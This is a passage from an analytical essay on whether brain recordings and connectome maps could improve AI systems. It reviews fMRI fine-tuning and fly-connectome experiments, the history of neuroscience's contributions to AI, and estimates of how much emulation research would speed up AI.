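where λ sets how much the second task counts. The label "cat" or "dog" provides at most one bit of information per picture. A recording of someone looking at the picture provides thousands of numbers, which may reflect what else the person noticed and which other pictures their brain treats as similar. Matching those numbers could push the classifier towards concepts that generalise the way people's do. Marblestone suggests that it might help with adversarial attacks, for example.

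Branwen also expects this to happen long before anyone emulates a human brain, because researchers will collect partial data for years before they scan a whole one, and somebody will try to train AI on that data. Partial data could help because it only has to steer training towards good solutions. One objection is that evolution fitted the brain's architecture to its own neurons, so the architecture may be of little use to artificial ones. This is a stronger argument against copying the brain's wiring than against copying its activity, because a network with any workable architecture can learn to match brain activity.

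The main obstacle to training AI on brain data is the shortage of recordings, so Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, suggests saving them for the most valuable steps of training. Developers already refine chatbots with people's ratings of their answers and with written examples of step-by-step reasoning. Donoso proposes versions of both methods that also use brain signals. The paper is theoretical. Donoso argues that brain activity must contain more information than behaviour because it produces behaviour. This is true of the brain's full activity, but a scan captures only a small and noisy part of it.

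### Information in recordings and in text

By a rough calculation, brain recordings hold far less information than the text used to train language models. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. A token is about four characters long, and English carries roughly one bit of information per character, so this text holds about 6 × 10^13 bits.

For fMRI, suppose that a voxel's responses to two viewings of the same film correlate at 0.2. A fifth of the variation is then a repeatable response and the rest is noise. If both follow a bell curve, each reading carries

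−½ log₂(1 − 0.2) ≈ 0.16 bits

about the repeatable response. The amount of information in the 14,000 hours that Stanford plans to record depends on how many readings are independent. A generous count treats every two-millimetre voxel as independent in every image, with one image every two seconds. A cautious count allows for the slow, blurred blood response and assumes 1,000 independent regions and one independent reading every ten seconds.

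| Data | Assumptions | Bits | Shortfall against text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3's training text | 15 trillion tokens, 4 bits each | 6 × 10^13 | – |
| Stanford's planned fMRI, generous count | 150,000 voxels, 25 million images | 6 × 10^11 | 100-fold |
| Public recordings of single neurons in animals | 3.3 million neuron-hours, 4 spikes per second, 2 bits per spike | 10^11 | 600-fold |
| Stanford's planned fMRI, cautious count | 1,000 regions, 5 million readings each | 8 × 10^8 | 75,000-fold |

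At $1,000 per hour of scanning, using fMRI to collect as much information as the text contains would cost about $1.4 billion by the generous estimate and $1 trillion by the cautious one.

But Branwen's argument is about how much a recording adds to behaviour, and scanning compares better on that measure. Someone typing 40 words a minute produces between three and four bits a second. A scanner collects 16 bits a second from the same person by the low estimate and 12,000 by the high one. A scan therefore collects more data than typing per hour of a person's time. More text data is available because billions of people have already written it for their own reasons, and developers can copy it almost for free.

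Much of the fMRI signal that repeats from one viewing of a film to the next reflects the film's pictures and sound, which an AI system can get from the film itself. The useful part is the information the brain adds, and nobody knows how much of that there is.

### Networks trained on recordings

The best-known early test with image networks, from 2019, used mice. Zhe Li, Andreas Tolias and colleagues recorded thousands of neurons while the mice looked at pictures. The responses were noisy, so the researchers trained a model to predict them and used its predictions to work out which pictures produce similar activity in the mouse's visual cortex. They then trained an image classifier with a penalty for differing from the mouse's cortex in which pictures it represented as similar. The classifier did about as well as an ordinary one on clean images, but substantially better than both the ordinary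 classifier and control networks on noisy ones. It also resisted adversarial attacks better.

The predictor is important to Branwen's proposal because a good one can supply responses to millions of images that no animal ever saw, which eases the shortage of data. But it can't supply anything about the brain that the original recordings missed.

For language, the most informative test comes from Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*. They fine-tuned three language models, BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, on fMRI from people reading stories. In one of the two datasets, eight people read a chapter of a Harry Potter book, one word every half second, for about 40 minutes each. The models practised their usual task of predicting words while also learning from the scans, and Merlin and Toneva made three versions of each:

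- The brain-tuned version learned to predict the reader's scans.
- The misaligned version trained in reverse, so that its internal activity would reveal as little as possible about the scans.
- The control also trained in reverse, but with the scans in scrambled order, so there was no real link between text and brain for it to lose.

Merlin and Toneva compared the versions on more than 200 datasets by testing how well a small classifier could extract information about grammar, meaning or reasoning from each model's internal activity. Brain-tuned models beat the control for every combination of language model and fMRI dataset. Misaligned models generally did worse than the control, although the results for GPT-2 were weaker and, on one dataset, inconsistent.

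This is better evidence than most, but it doesn't yet give developers a reason to buy scanners. The brain-tuned models also beat the original models without fine-tuning in most combinations, but the originals did better in some. The control was trained in reverse, unlike the brain-tuned version, so some of the gap could come from damage to the control. Tuning a version on scrambled scans without the reversal would settle whether it does. The main score counts how often one model significantly beats another, so it doesn't show whether the gains are large enough to matter.

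Speech models show similar gains. *Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain* (2025) describes the usual method, in which a model is given the same audio as a person in a scanner and trained to reconstruct that person's fMRI. Researchers tune a separate model for each participant. In earlier work with this method, Omer Moussa and colleagues found that tuned models did better on tasks that depend on the meaning of speech. They used models tuned on scrambled scans as a control. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) reports gains in how well the models match brains, which helps neuroscientists but does not make a speech model more capable.

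*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes an experiment on the largest models in this line of research, ten language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The experimenters looked for directions in a model's internal activity that matched fMRI patterns from people doing mental tasks. They then pushed the model's activity along those directions while it worked, without training it on brain data. Accuracy on reasoning problems rose by up to 13 percentage points.

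If that result holds up, it is the closest thing so far to a gain in general ability. But 13 points is the best case, and the brain data may not have caused it. Trying many ways of adjusting a model will turn up some that raise its score, so a fair test would compare the result with directions taken from scrambled scans after an equally long search.

### A connectome as the network

Experiments with connectomes can compare the real map with a randomly rewired one, as Jin and colleagues did for their walking fly. This control is especially clean because every neuron keeps its number of connections, so any advantage of the real map must come from the pattern of those connections. Other experiments have used tasks that flies don't perform.

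*Biological Processing Units* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2025) used the wiring of a fly larva's brain, which has about 3,000 neurons. It fixed every connection strength at its measured value and trained only the input and output layers. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (Cho, Kang and Kim, 2026) used a male fly's whole nervous system, but kept only the pattern of its 25.6 million connections and trained the strength of each one. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo, 2026) connected a model of the fly's eye to the wiring map of a female fly. Training could weaken connections or flip their signs, but could not make them stronger than measured.

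| Experiment | Task | Real wiring | Comparison network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Handwritten digits | 98% | 97%, fixed random layer |
| Yu and colleagues | Small photographs, ten categories | 58% | 52%, fixed random layer |
| Cho and colleagues | Sums up to 100 | 92.8% | 67.9%, rewired map |
| Cho and colleagues | Matching descriptions to sequences of sensations | 61.6% | 44.2%, rewired map |
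| Correig-Fraga and colleagues | Telling circles from stars | 64% | 70%, freely rewired map |

The larval brain's lead is hard to interpret because Yu's comparison network differed in more than its wiring. Signals pass through the comparison network once but circulate through the larval network for several steps. Yu and colleagues also enlarged the larval network up to fivefold by adding artificial neurons, connected at random according to the larva's overall statistics. Accuracy on photographs kept rising as the network grew, so size and general organisation probably matter more here than exact connections.

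In their chess experiments, a player built around the larval network solved about 60% of puzzles after training on only 10,000 games, nearly ten times as many as transformers trained on the same amount of data. But this player had an advantage, because the software gave it each position as a graph of all the possible moves, while a transformer has to learn how the pieces move. A separate trained network also processed the graph before the larval network received it. A different player, which read the board through an image-style network instead of a move graph, solved 92% with the help of a search six moves deep. Replacing the larval network in each player with a random one, and changing nothing else, would show how much the wiring contributed.

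The adding network is stronger evidence. Cho and colleagues trained it on 3,584 sums and tested it on 792 new ones. Its worst training run scored 78.8%, which was still above the average for rewired maps. In the language task, the network received simulated sensations through the fly's leg neurons, such as strong pressure on one leg followed by weak movement of another. It then had to match two opposite orders of events to the right descriptions. Guessing would score about 17%. In a further test against 20 rewired maps, the real wiring scored 71.4% and the best rewired map scored 58.9%.

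This is the best evidence so far that a real connectome can help with tasks unrelated to the animal's life, though the ones tested are tiny by the standards of modern AI. The advantage may simply come from two-way connections, which could help a network hold information while it works. About 30% of connections in the real map are matched by one in the opposite direction, compared with about 0.5% in the rewired maps. If this explains the advantage, a developer can add two-way connections to a random network without using a fly connectome. Cho and colleagues suggest testing this with rewired maps that preserve two-way connections.

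In Correig-Fraga's experiments, by contrast, the real map of the fly's wiring did worse than maps with random long-range connections, even after the researchers pruned those maps until their total wiring was no longer than the fly's. It outperformed only maps that were shuffled so that connections kept roughly their original lengths. The researchers conclude that the fly's wiring is efficient given the drawbacks of long connections. Chip designers also have to limit long connections, but the drawbacks on a chip differ from those in a fly's brain. The task may also have put the real map at a disadvantage, because signals had only three steps to get from the eye to the output, and long connections got them there sooner.

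### Advantages that depend on the comparison

*Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (Dhiman, 2026) shows how an unfair comparison can make real brain wiring look better than random wiring. Dhiman compared the two in Lappalainen's model of the fly's motion-detection circuit. When both networks started from parameters already trained on the real wiring, the real wiring had an error of 0.514 after five training steps and the random network 0.698. The gap vanished when both started from the same random parameters. The real wiring also had much lower activity at first, which might have saved energy, but that advantage disappeared against a rewired network with the same number of connections per neuron.

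Dhiman tested the networks at only five and ten training steps, when they had hardly begun to learn. Dhiman also made only 250,000 swaps, each affecting two connections, in a map of 1.5 million connections, so at least two-thirds of the original connections survived. Cho and colleagues made five swaps per connection and left less than 1% of the original connections in place. Dhiman's experiment is therefore good evidence that the original advantage was false, but weak evidence that the real wiring has no advantage after full training.

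A related bias can arise before training starts. Modellers have to choose the numbers that a connectome leaves out, and they often adjust them until the real wiring works. They then give the same numbers to the shuffled version. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, calculates the false advantage this creates when both wirings are equally good:

bias = σ(1 − ρ)λ.

Here σ is how much scores typically vary between settings, ρ is the correlation between the two wirings' scores, and λ grows as the modeller becomes more selective. If σ is 10 percentage points, ρ is 0.5, and the modeller keeps only the settings in which the real wiring scores in its top tenth, then λ is about 1.75 and the real wiring seems almost 9 points better than it is.

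Tuning each wiring separately removes this bias, but the best settings may be ones no fly has. Liu found this in a model of the fly's learning centre. The real wiring scored 9 points higher than a shuffled version when both used the same settings, and it also scored higher when Liu tuned each separately. When Liu allowed only settings consistent with recordings from real flies, the real wiring scored 9 points lower than the shuffled version. It failed to learn at all at the most likely value of one key setting, so the model must lack something that the fly has.

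Other advantages remained in every comparison. Liu's model learned better when reward and punishment signals travelled through separate groups of neurons, as they do in flies. A general principle like this may be more useful to AI developers than the map, because they can apply it to networks that look nothing like a fly's brain.

Other work on the fly gives similarly mixed results. Yad and Nabila (2026), in *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, describe an earlier test of the circuit that tracks which way a fly is facing. The real wiring held a direction more accurately than 24 of 30 rewired versions, which is too few to rule out chance. When the network had to keep track of turns and all the relevant neurons received the turning signal evenly, all 30 rewired versions did better than the real wiring. Park (2026), in *Null-model treatment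 of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, found that the conclusion about fly wiring as a starting point for simulated evolution depended on how the rewired versions treated connections near the senses and muscles. Cho and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment in which small pieces of fly wiring performed about as well as random networks overall but tolerated the loss of neurons better.

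### Gains at larger scale

The most consistent gains are in robustness. Models of V1 and recordings from mice both made image classifiers harder to fool, and the mouse experiment included control networks. Gains in data efficiency are less certain, because the clearest example is a network that learned addition from a few thousand sums, and its success may be due to its two-way connections. Evidence for broader ability comes mainly from steering and from fine-tuned language models, whose gains over the originals were inconsistent.

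None of these results shows that brain data would improve a frontier model. The largest language model that Merlin and Toneva tuned has about a billion parameters, while Moonshot's 2025 open-weight model, Kimi K2, has a trillion. Only the steering experiment used models at least about a fifteenth the size of Kimi K2, and it changed how already trained models behaved without teaching them anything new.

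Some of the gains may also shrink as training data grows. A built-in assumption about how to solve a problem helps most when a network has little data, because with more data an ordinary network can learn the same solution or a better one. FlyVision fits this pattern. It outscored ResNet18 on handwritten digits, 99.3% to 99.2%, when both were trained from scratch, but trailed by five points on small photographs and by nearly three on ImageNet. The larval chess player that used the move graph improved by only four points when its training data grew from 10,000 games to a million.

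Robustness may be an exception, because more data has not made networks immune to adversarial attacks. Brain recordings could also stay useful if they contain information that people never write down, as Branwen and Donoso hope they do. A developer could test this by fine-tuning open-weight models of several sizes on the same scans and checking whether the gain shrinks as the models grow. Scrambled scans and an equal amount of extra text would serve as controls. The scans already exist, and fine-tuning costs far less than training a large model from scratch.

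## How much past AI progress came from neuroscience

AI researchers have borrowed ideas from brain research for more than 80 years, a much longer record than the recent experiments provide. The clearest examples are the artificial neuron and the networks that first made computers good at recognising images, both of which drew on physiology from the early 1960s or before. Few of the major advances since 2010 drew much on neuroscience, and none of the well-known cases depended on a wiring map or a brain simulation.

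### Two readings of the same history

In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017) make the best-known case that AI owes much to neuroscience. All four authors worked at DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis co-founded. They argue that neuroscience suggests new algorithms and can validate old ones, because evidence that the brain uses an algorithm gives engineers a reason to persist with it. In *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, Zador, Escola and colleagues (2023) call neuroscience "an essential driver" of AI progress. The paper's 27 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, two pioneers of deep learning.

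Gershman (2024) reviewed the same examples in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* and concluded that AI researchers took only loose inspiration from the brain, while "ideas flowed mostly in the other direction".

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as neuroscience. Hassabis and colleagues include psychology and cognitive science, so they credit neuroscience with ideas that came from experiments on animal behaviour, even if nobody studied the animals' brains. They also say that the physical details of neurons matter less to them than the brain's algorithms, and they contrast their approach with the Blue Brain Project's. They concede that AI researchers have rarely been able to take a complete solution from the brain. So even their strong claim about neuroscience's influence on AI gives only limited support to brain mapping and simulation.

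### Artificial neurons

McCulloch and Pitts based their 1943 model on the fact, already known to physiologists, that a neuron either fires a spike or doesn't. The rest of the model was poor biology. The historian Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine that it was "complete rubbish" because nervous systems aren't wired that way.

The McCulloch and Pitts paper on artificial neurons was still influential. It was the only work cited in John von Neumann's 1945 report on the design of digital computers, according to The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt described a network of such neurons that learned from corrections. Neuroscience deserves the credit for the artificial neuron because its inventors were trying to describe brains. A mathematician might have reached the same equations without studying brains, since an artificial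 neuron only adds up weighted inputs and applies a simple function to the total.

Backpropagation, the method that trains networks with many layers, comes from calculus rather than neuroscience. It works out how much each connection contributed to an error, starting from the output and moving back layer by layer. Hassabis and colleagues point out that neuroscientists and cognitive scientists were the first to appreciate what it meant for AI, though the credit belongs to those people more than to any finding about the brain. Neuroscientists have since spent years asking whether brains do something similar. One objection was that backpropagation seemed to need feedback connections that exactly mirror the forward ones, and brains lack these. In 2016 AI researchers showed that fixed, random feedback connections can be enough.

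*Why AI Is Doomed Without Neuroscience*, a 2022 essay from The Algorithmic Bridge, argues that AI developers made a serious mistake by hardly changing the artificial neuron since 1943, although a real neuron may be about a hundred times more complex. The same history can also support the view that AI doesn't need neuroscience, because AI systems have improved quickly even though their developers ignored eight decades of discoveries about neurons.

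### Convolutional networks

Convolutional networks are the best example for the strong claim. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported using electrodes to find what single neurons in a cat's visual cortex responded to. Some cells, which they called simple cells, responded to light only in one small part of the cat's view. Hubel and Wiesel later described complex cells, which respond to a feature over a wider area. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built a network with alternating layers based on the two cell types. LeCun and colleagues trained a similar network with backpropagation in 1989 to read handwritten digits, and after 2012 such networks became the dominant method in computer vision.

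Gershman accepts that the inspiration was real but argues that the most useful part of the convolutional network's design, applying the same small filter at every position in the image, contradicted the biology. A filter of 5 by 5 pixels fits in 24 × 24 = 576 positions on an image of 28 by 28 pixels. A network with a separate filter for each position would have to learn 576 × 25 = 14,400 connection strengths, but a network that shares one filter learns 25.

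Simple cells differ from one another. In the 1959 study, the areas they responded to ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across and had different layouts. Thirty-six of the 45 cells responded to only one eye, and nine to both. Engineers wanted a network that could recognise a digit anywhere on the page, and copying one filter across the whole image was a good way to get that, regardless of how cats' cells work.

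Neuroscience still seems to have supplied the overall plan of repeated layers of small local filters, each followed by pooling over a wider area, though someone might have found it later by trial and error. Zador and colleagues attribute the decades between the discovery and its use to a lack of researchers trained in both fields. That shortage may explain some of the delay before 1980. Slow computers and small datasets better explain the delay after 1989, because the design existed by then.

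### Temporal-difference learning and dopamine

Temporal-difference learning is a way to learn from rewards that arrive late. The learner keeps an estimate V(s) of how much reward will follow from each situation s. When it moves from s to a new situation s′ and receives a reward r, it calculates

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where γ is a number slightly below one that makes distant rewards count for less. If δ is positive, things are going better than expected, and the learner raises V(s).

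This explains a result from animal psychology that earlier theories had trouble explaining. A dog that has learned that a bell means food will also start to respond to a light that comes before the bell, even if food has never followed the light. In the equation, the bell already has a high V, so δ is positive when the bell follows the light, and the light's value goes up.

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto wanted to explain animal conditioning experiments as well as build machines that learn, so Hassabis and colleagues describe their algorithm, temporal-difference learning, as inseparable from research on animals. The best evidence on the sceptical side comes from Gershman's reply. Sutton and Barto published major papers on conditioning in 1981 and 1990, using largely the same experiments, but only the second used temporal-difference learning, which Sutton had worked out by 1988. If the experiments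 had been enough to suggest the algorithm, it should have appeared in 1981. The mathematics had changed by the second paper, so the algorithm seems to have come from engineering, as a solution to a problem from psychology.

The brain data came in 1997, when Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that dopamine neurons fire in a pattern much like δ. Zador and colleagues cite this paper among the work that inspired reinforcement learning, but it appeared nine years after Sutton's. The finding still fits the second kind of help Hassabis and colleagues describe, because it suggested the algorithm was on the right track. Neither group names a developer who changed their approach because of it.

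### Experience replay

In 2013 DeepMind trained a single design of network to play seven Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, stored the program's most recent million frames of play and trained it on random batches of 32, a technique called experience replay. They gave three reasons for it:

- The program can learn from each experience more than once.
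- Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so learning from them in order is inefficient.
- A program that learns only from what it is doing now can get stuck in a feedback loop.

All three are engineering reasons. Two years later, Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* called the same technique "neurobiologically inspired". In 2017, Hassabis and colleagues wrote that theories of memory had directly inspired it. According to those theories, the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and replays them during rest so that the cortex can learn them slowly.

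The dates don't support this account. Mnih and colleagues credited replay to Lin's *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based on Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (1992), which introduced it as one of three ways to speed up learning. The theory of the brain that Hassabis and colleagues cite dates from 1995, and it came partly from AI. The researchers who proposed it say they were partly trying to solve a problem in artificial neural networks, which tend to forget an old task when they learn a new one.

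Neuroscience may have encouraged someone at DeepMind to revive an old technique, although the 2013 paper contains no sign of this. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) describes a later refinement, in which the program replays its most useful experiences more often. It did better than ordinary replay on 41 of 49 games. Hassabis and colleagues compare this refinement with the hippocampus, which seems to favour rewarding events. But Mnih and colleagues had already suggested it in 2013, modelling it on an existing engineering method.

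### Attention and the transformer

AI researchers use "attention" for two techniques with different histories. In the first, an image network processes one part of a picture at a time, much as people move their eyes around a scene. Several groups built such networks around 2010, drawing on research into visual attention.

The second led to today's language models. Early translation networks compressed a whole sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers before translating it, which worked badly for long sentences. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, let the network look back at the original sentence instead. For each new word, the network assigns weights to all the original words and takes a weighted average. They give the fixed-length bottleneck as their motive, and their summary doesn't mention brains. Bengio also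 co-wrote the 2023 paper with Zador, which says only that the brain "loosely" inspired attention in neural networks.

The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, relies on this second kind of attention. It compares every word in a passage with the others, which takes up to a million comparisons for 1,000 words. In training it can make all these comparisons at once, whereas a listener hears the words one at a time. The Transmitter calls transformers "un-brain-like" because they have no internal dynamics and no sense of time.

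The recurrent networks that transformers replaced were in one respect more like brains, because they processed words in order and fed their own activity back into themselves. Zador and colleagues see the loss of these feedback loops as a missed opportunity, especially for saving energy. They may be right about energy, but developers achieved the most important design advance in recent AI by removing a brain-like feature.

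### Elastic weight consolidation

The paper describing one algorithm does cite modern images of living brains. Synapses often sit on tiny bulges called dendritic spines, which microscopes can film in a living mouse. When a mouse learns a skill, some spines grow and stay large for months, even if the mouse learns other things. If researchers shrink just those spines, the mouse loses the skill.

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, took from this the idea of protecting the connections that matter most for an old task. While their network learns task B, it minimises

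L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ (λ/2) F_i (θ_i − θ*_A,i)².

L_B is the error on task B, θ_i is the strength of connection i, and θ*_A,i is the strength it had after task A. The sum pulls each connection back towards its old value, as a spring would. F_i is the stiffness of the spring on connection i, and it is larger for connections that matter more to task A. λ sets how much task A counts overall.

The method worked in small tests. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a program on ten Atari games in turn and scored each game from 0 to 1, where 1 meant human level or better. With ordinary training, the total stayed below 1 because the program never learned to play more than one game. With the springs, it learned several. In a test on handwritten digits, making every spring equally stiff failed because it left the network too little freedom to learn new tasks. The method therefore depends on F_i to set the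 stiffness of each spring. Kirkpatrick and colleagues couldn't get F_i from the mouse images, so they derived it from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on new evidence, and an approximation published in 1992.

The images may have prompted the idea, but a statistician could have reached it without them. The idea also seems to have had limited influence. *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021), a review, calls the method promising but says questions about its wider use remain open.

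### What kind of evidence the ideas needed

The last column of this table is a judgement.

| Idea in AI | Year | Related finding | Kind of evidence | Likely without neuroscience? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial neuron | 1943 | Neurons fire or stay silent | Early physiology | Perhaps, but later |
| Convolutional network | 1980 | Cells in a cat's visual cortex | Electrodes, one cell at a time | Perhaps, but later |
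| Temporal-difference learning | 1988 | Animals learn from signals of reward | Behaviour | Probably |
| Experience replay | 1992 | Replay in the hippocampus | Electrodes, mostly after the AI work | Yes |
| Attention in translation | 2014 | Visual attention | Behaviour and electrodes, loosely | Yes |
| Transformer | 2017 | None | None | Yes |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 2016 | Lasting growth of spines in mice | Images of living brains | Probably |

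Only the last idea drew on brain imaging, and none drew on a connectome or a large simulation. Zador and colleagues acknowledge that the neuroscience findings that guide AI are often decades old.

This record counts only moderately against brain mapping, because the best maps are so new. There was no complete map of a fly brain before 2024. But the worm's wiring has been available since 1986 and fMRI since the early 1990s, and neither has produced an idea on these lists. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, launched the MICrONS project specifically to inspire new AI algorithms. Zador and colleagues praise the project's data but don't name an algorithm that came from it.

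Gershman argues that more data hasn't led to more borrowing because scientists can't read a principle off a recording. They first need a theory to know what to look for. Neuroscientists have often taken these theories from other fields, such as information theory from communications engineering. Hubel and Wiesel are a partial counterexample, since they discovered by accident that cells in the visual cortex respond most strongly to edges. But an engineer with a purpose in mind still had to turn that finding into a neural network.

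### An estimate of the acceleration

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, the 2026 memo posted on LessWrong, uses this history to estimate how much $100 million of emulation research would speed up AI. An AI model, Anthropic's Claude, mostly wrote the appendix that contains the estimate, and the memo labels its appendices as rough. The arithmetic is short:

- Neuroscience supplies about 3% of AI progress.
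- The world spends $1 billion to $2 billion a year on the relevant kinds of neuroscience, so $100 million is about 7% of a year's spending.
- 3% × 7% = 0.21%, and 0.21% of a year is about 0.8 days.

The memo's low estimate is 0.2 days and its high one about 4. It gives these figures "per year of AI timeline", but its own reasoning implies a total. Suppose AGI is T years away, neuroscience supplies a share F of the progress needed, and relevant spending is S dollars a year. Then the time saved is

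F × T × $100 million / (S × T) = F × $100 million / S.

T cancels out, so a single grant of $100 million saves 0.8 days in total, whether AGI is five years away or twenty. Saving 0.8 days for every year of the timeline would take $100 million every year.

### The choice of innovations

The 3% comes partly from a list of 20 advances in deep learning. The memo rates the influence of neuroscience as strong on two of them, the neural network and the convolutional network. It rates the influence as weak on five, including temporal-difference learning, replay and attention, and finds none on the other 13. It concludes from this that neuroscience supplied 20% of progress over the field's whole history, about 5% over the past 15 years and a negligible amount over the past five.

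It doesn't explain how it turned the ratings into percentages, but they are easy to approximate. If a strong influence counts as 1 and a weak one as 0.4, the whole list gives

(2 + 5 × 0.4) / 20 = 20%.

The 13 advances since 2011 include two weak influences and no strong ones, which gives 0.8 / 13, or about 6%.

Hassabis and colleagues would dispute some of the ratings. They say that the randomness of real neurons motivated dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network. They also see roots in brain research for LSTM networks and word embeddings. The memo rates all three advances "none". Moving them to "weak" raises the figure for the whole history to 26% and the figure since 2011 to 12%, so the recent share is clearly sensitive to a few debatable ratings.

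Counting also treats every advance as equally important. Hardly anything else on the list would exist without the artificial neuron, whereas many of the other advances were not essential to AI. However, the list leaves out faster chips and larger datasets, which have driven much of AI's progress and owe little to neuroscience. For a forecast, neuroscience's share of recent advances is a better guide than its share over the whole history, which includes one-time contributions such as the artificial neuron.

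### The argument from spending

The memo also includes an argument based on budgets. AI research and development costs $100 billion to $200 billion a year, while relevant neuroscience costs $2 billion to $4 billion, about 2% as much. According to this argument, if neuroscience contributed much more than 2% of AI progress, AI companies would be making a huge mistake by not funding more of it.

AI companies' low spending on neuroscience is weak evidence that it has little value for AI. A company that pays for basic research can't easily keep rivals from using the results, so companies tend to underfund it even when it is valuable. The benefits may also take decades to arrive. No AI company would have paid for Hubel and Wiesel's experiments in 1959. The memo argues that companies would be making too large a mistake for short-term thinking to explain. But spending measures what research costs,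 and a cheap experiment can be worth far more than an expensive training run.

The memo is also inconsistent about the size of neuroscience budgets. It uses $2 billion to $4 billion here, $1 billion to $2 billion in the main calculation and $0.5 billion elsewhere. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Share of AI progress | Share of a year's spending | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
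| Memo's central estimate | 3% | 7% | 0.8 days |
| Memo's single most likely value for neuroscience's share | 0% | 7% | None |
| Share over the whole history of AI | 20% | 7% | 5 days |
| Relevant spending of $4 billion a year | 3% | 2.5% | 0.3 days |
| Relevant spending of $0.5 billion a year | 3% | 20% | 2 days |
| Memo's separate estimate for a rare breakthrough | 10% | 7% | 2.6 days |

All of these figures are small. They also all assume that a dollar spent on emulation helps AI as much as an average dollar of relevant neuroscience. That may overstate the value of emulation, since none of the past progress came from wiring maps.

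### A rare breakthrough

The 10% in the last row covers a different possibility, that deep learning stops improving because it lacks some principle that brains use, and neuroscientists find that principle. The memo assumes a 20% chance per decade of a discovery that brings AI forward by five years, which averages to one year gained per decade, or 10%. It calls these numbers generous.

History gives some support for the 20% figure. If the artificial neuron and the convolutional network both count as breakthroughs, neuroscience has produced two in about 83 years. At that rate, the chance of at least one in any decade is about 21%. There has been none since 1989, but a gap that long would happen about 40% of the time at the same rate, so it is only weak evidence that neuroscience has stopped producing breakthroughs. The five-year figure is harder to check, because nobody knows how much later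 AI researchers would have found either idea without neuroscience.

The average of 2.6 days is also misleading. If $100 million buys 0.7% of a decade's relevant research, it has about a 1 in 700 chance of producing the breakthrough and saving five years, and otherwise saves no time.

The calculation also assumes that any relevant research is equally likely to make the discovery. If the missing principle shows up only in a detailed map of a mammal's brain, the project that pays for the map matters far more than its budget suggests. Suppose a $100 million map accounted for a tenth of the 20% chance. The expected saving would then be 2% of five years, or about 37 days, nearly 50 times the memo's central estimate. This holds only if nobody else was about to make the map, and if AGI is more than five years away, since otherwise there would not be five years to save.

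*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts a larger effect than the memo does. It argues that solving between 5% and 95% of the problems of emulation would speed up AI, because extracting some useful abilities from the brain is easier than copying all of it. History supports part of this argument, since every successful borrowing so far has been partial. Convolutional networks, for example, needed only a rough idea of what a few types of cell do. But those borrowings also needed very little data, so they don't show that the next one depends on better scans.

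## Arguments about what better scans would teach AI researchers

Nobody has ever had a complete map of a mammal's brain, so there is no historical evidence of what one would teach AI developers. People who want or fear such a map have to argue from how brains and AI systems work. The most developed argument comes from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who thinks that mapping would do more to make AGI safe than to bring it closer. His argument is fairly convincing about the cortex, but weaker where he assumes that AGI will resemble a brain and that a brain's reward circuits add little to its intelligence.

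### What the cortex has learned and how it learns

*Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (Byrnes, 2023) divides the brain into two systems. One learns from experience and includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. The other, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists mostly of innate circuits that set an animal's drives.

According to Byrnes, a wiring map of the cortex mostly records what one animal has learned. Let w₀ be the connection strengths the animal started with, D its experience, and A its learning algorithm. The strengths it ends up with are

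w = A(w₀, D).

A map gives an estimate of w. The mapper doesn't know w₀ or most of D, so many algorithms could explain the same map. For example, suppose three programs fit a straight line to the same points. One solves an equation for the slope, another improves a guess in small steps, and a third tries random slopes and keeps the best. All three find nearly the same slope, so the slope doesn't show which program produced it.

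Byrnes also thinks neuroscientists already have most of the cortex data they need. In a 2026 exchange under *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, Byrnes points to thousands of studies of the circuits that recur throughout the cortex, and to atlases of which genes its cells use. If the cortex repeats much the same circuit everywhere, a complete map would add little to the existing map of one cubic millimetre.

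A map can still rule out some learning algorithms. Suppose one neuron forms two synapses close together on another neuron. Both synapses have been exposed to the same spikes, so if spike timing alone sets a synapse's strength, the two should be about equally strong. If maps show many unequal pairs, that rule is wrong or incomplete. Maps of animals' brains at different ages, or after different training, would be more informative because they would show what learning changes.

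These comparisons need small samples from many animals, not one complete brain. That supports Byrnes's view that a whole-brain map would reveal little about learning. But the cheaper microscopes and tracing software developed for such a map would also make the small comparisons easier, so the project could help find the brain's learning algorithm even if the map itself did not.

### Circuits for drives and rewards

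Byrnes expects much more from a map of the hypothalamus and brainstem, which he estimates together contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons. Each group has its own job, such as tracking loneliness. Researchers carefully characterise about ten of them a year, so 3,000 would take 300 years. A map could show which groups are most worth studying, though Byrnes doesn't expect it to replace the experiments.

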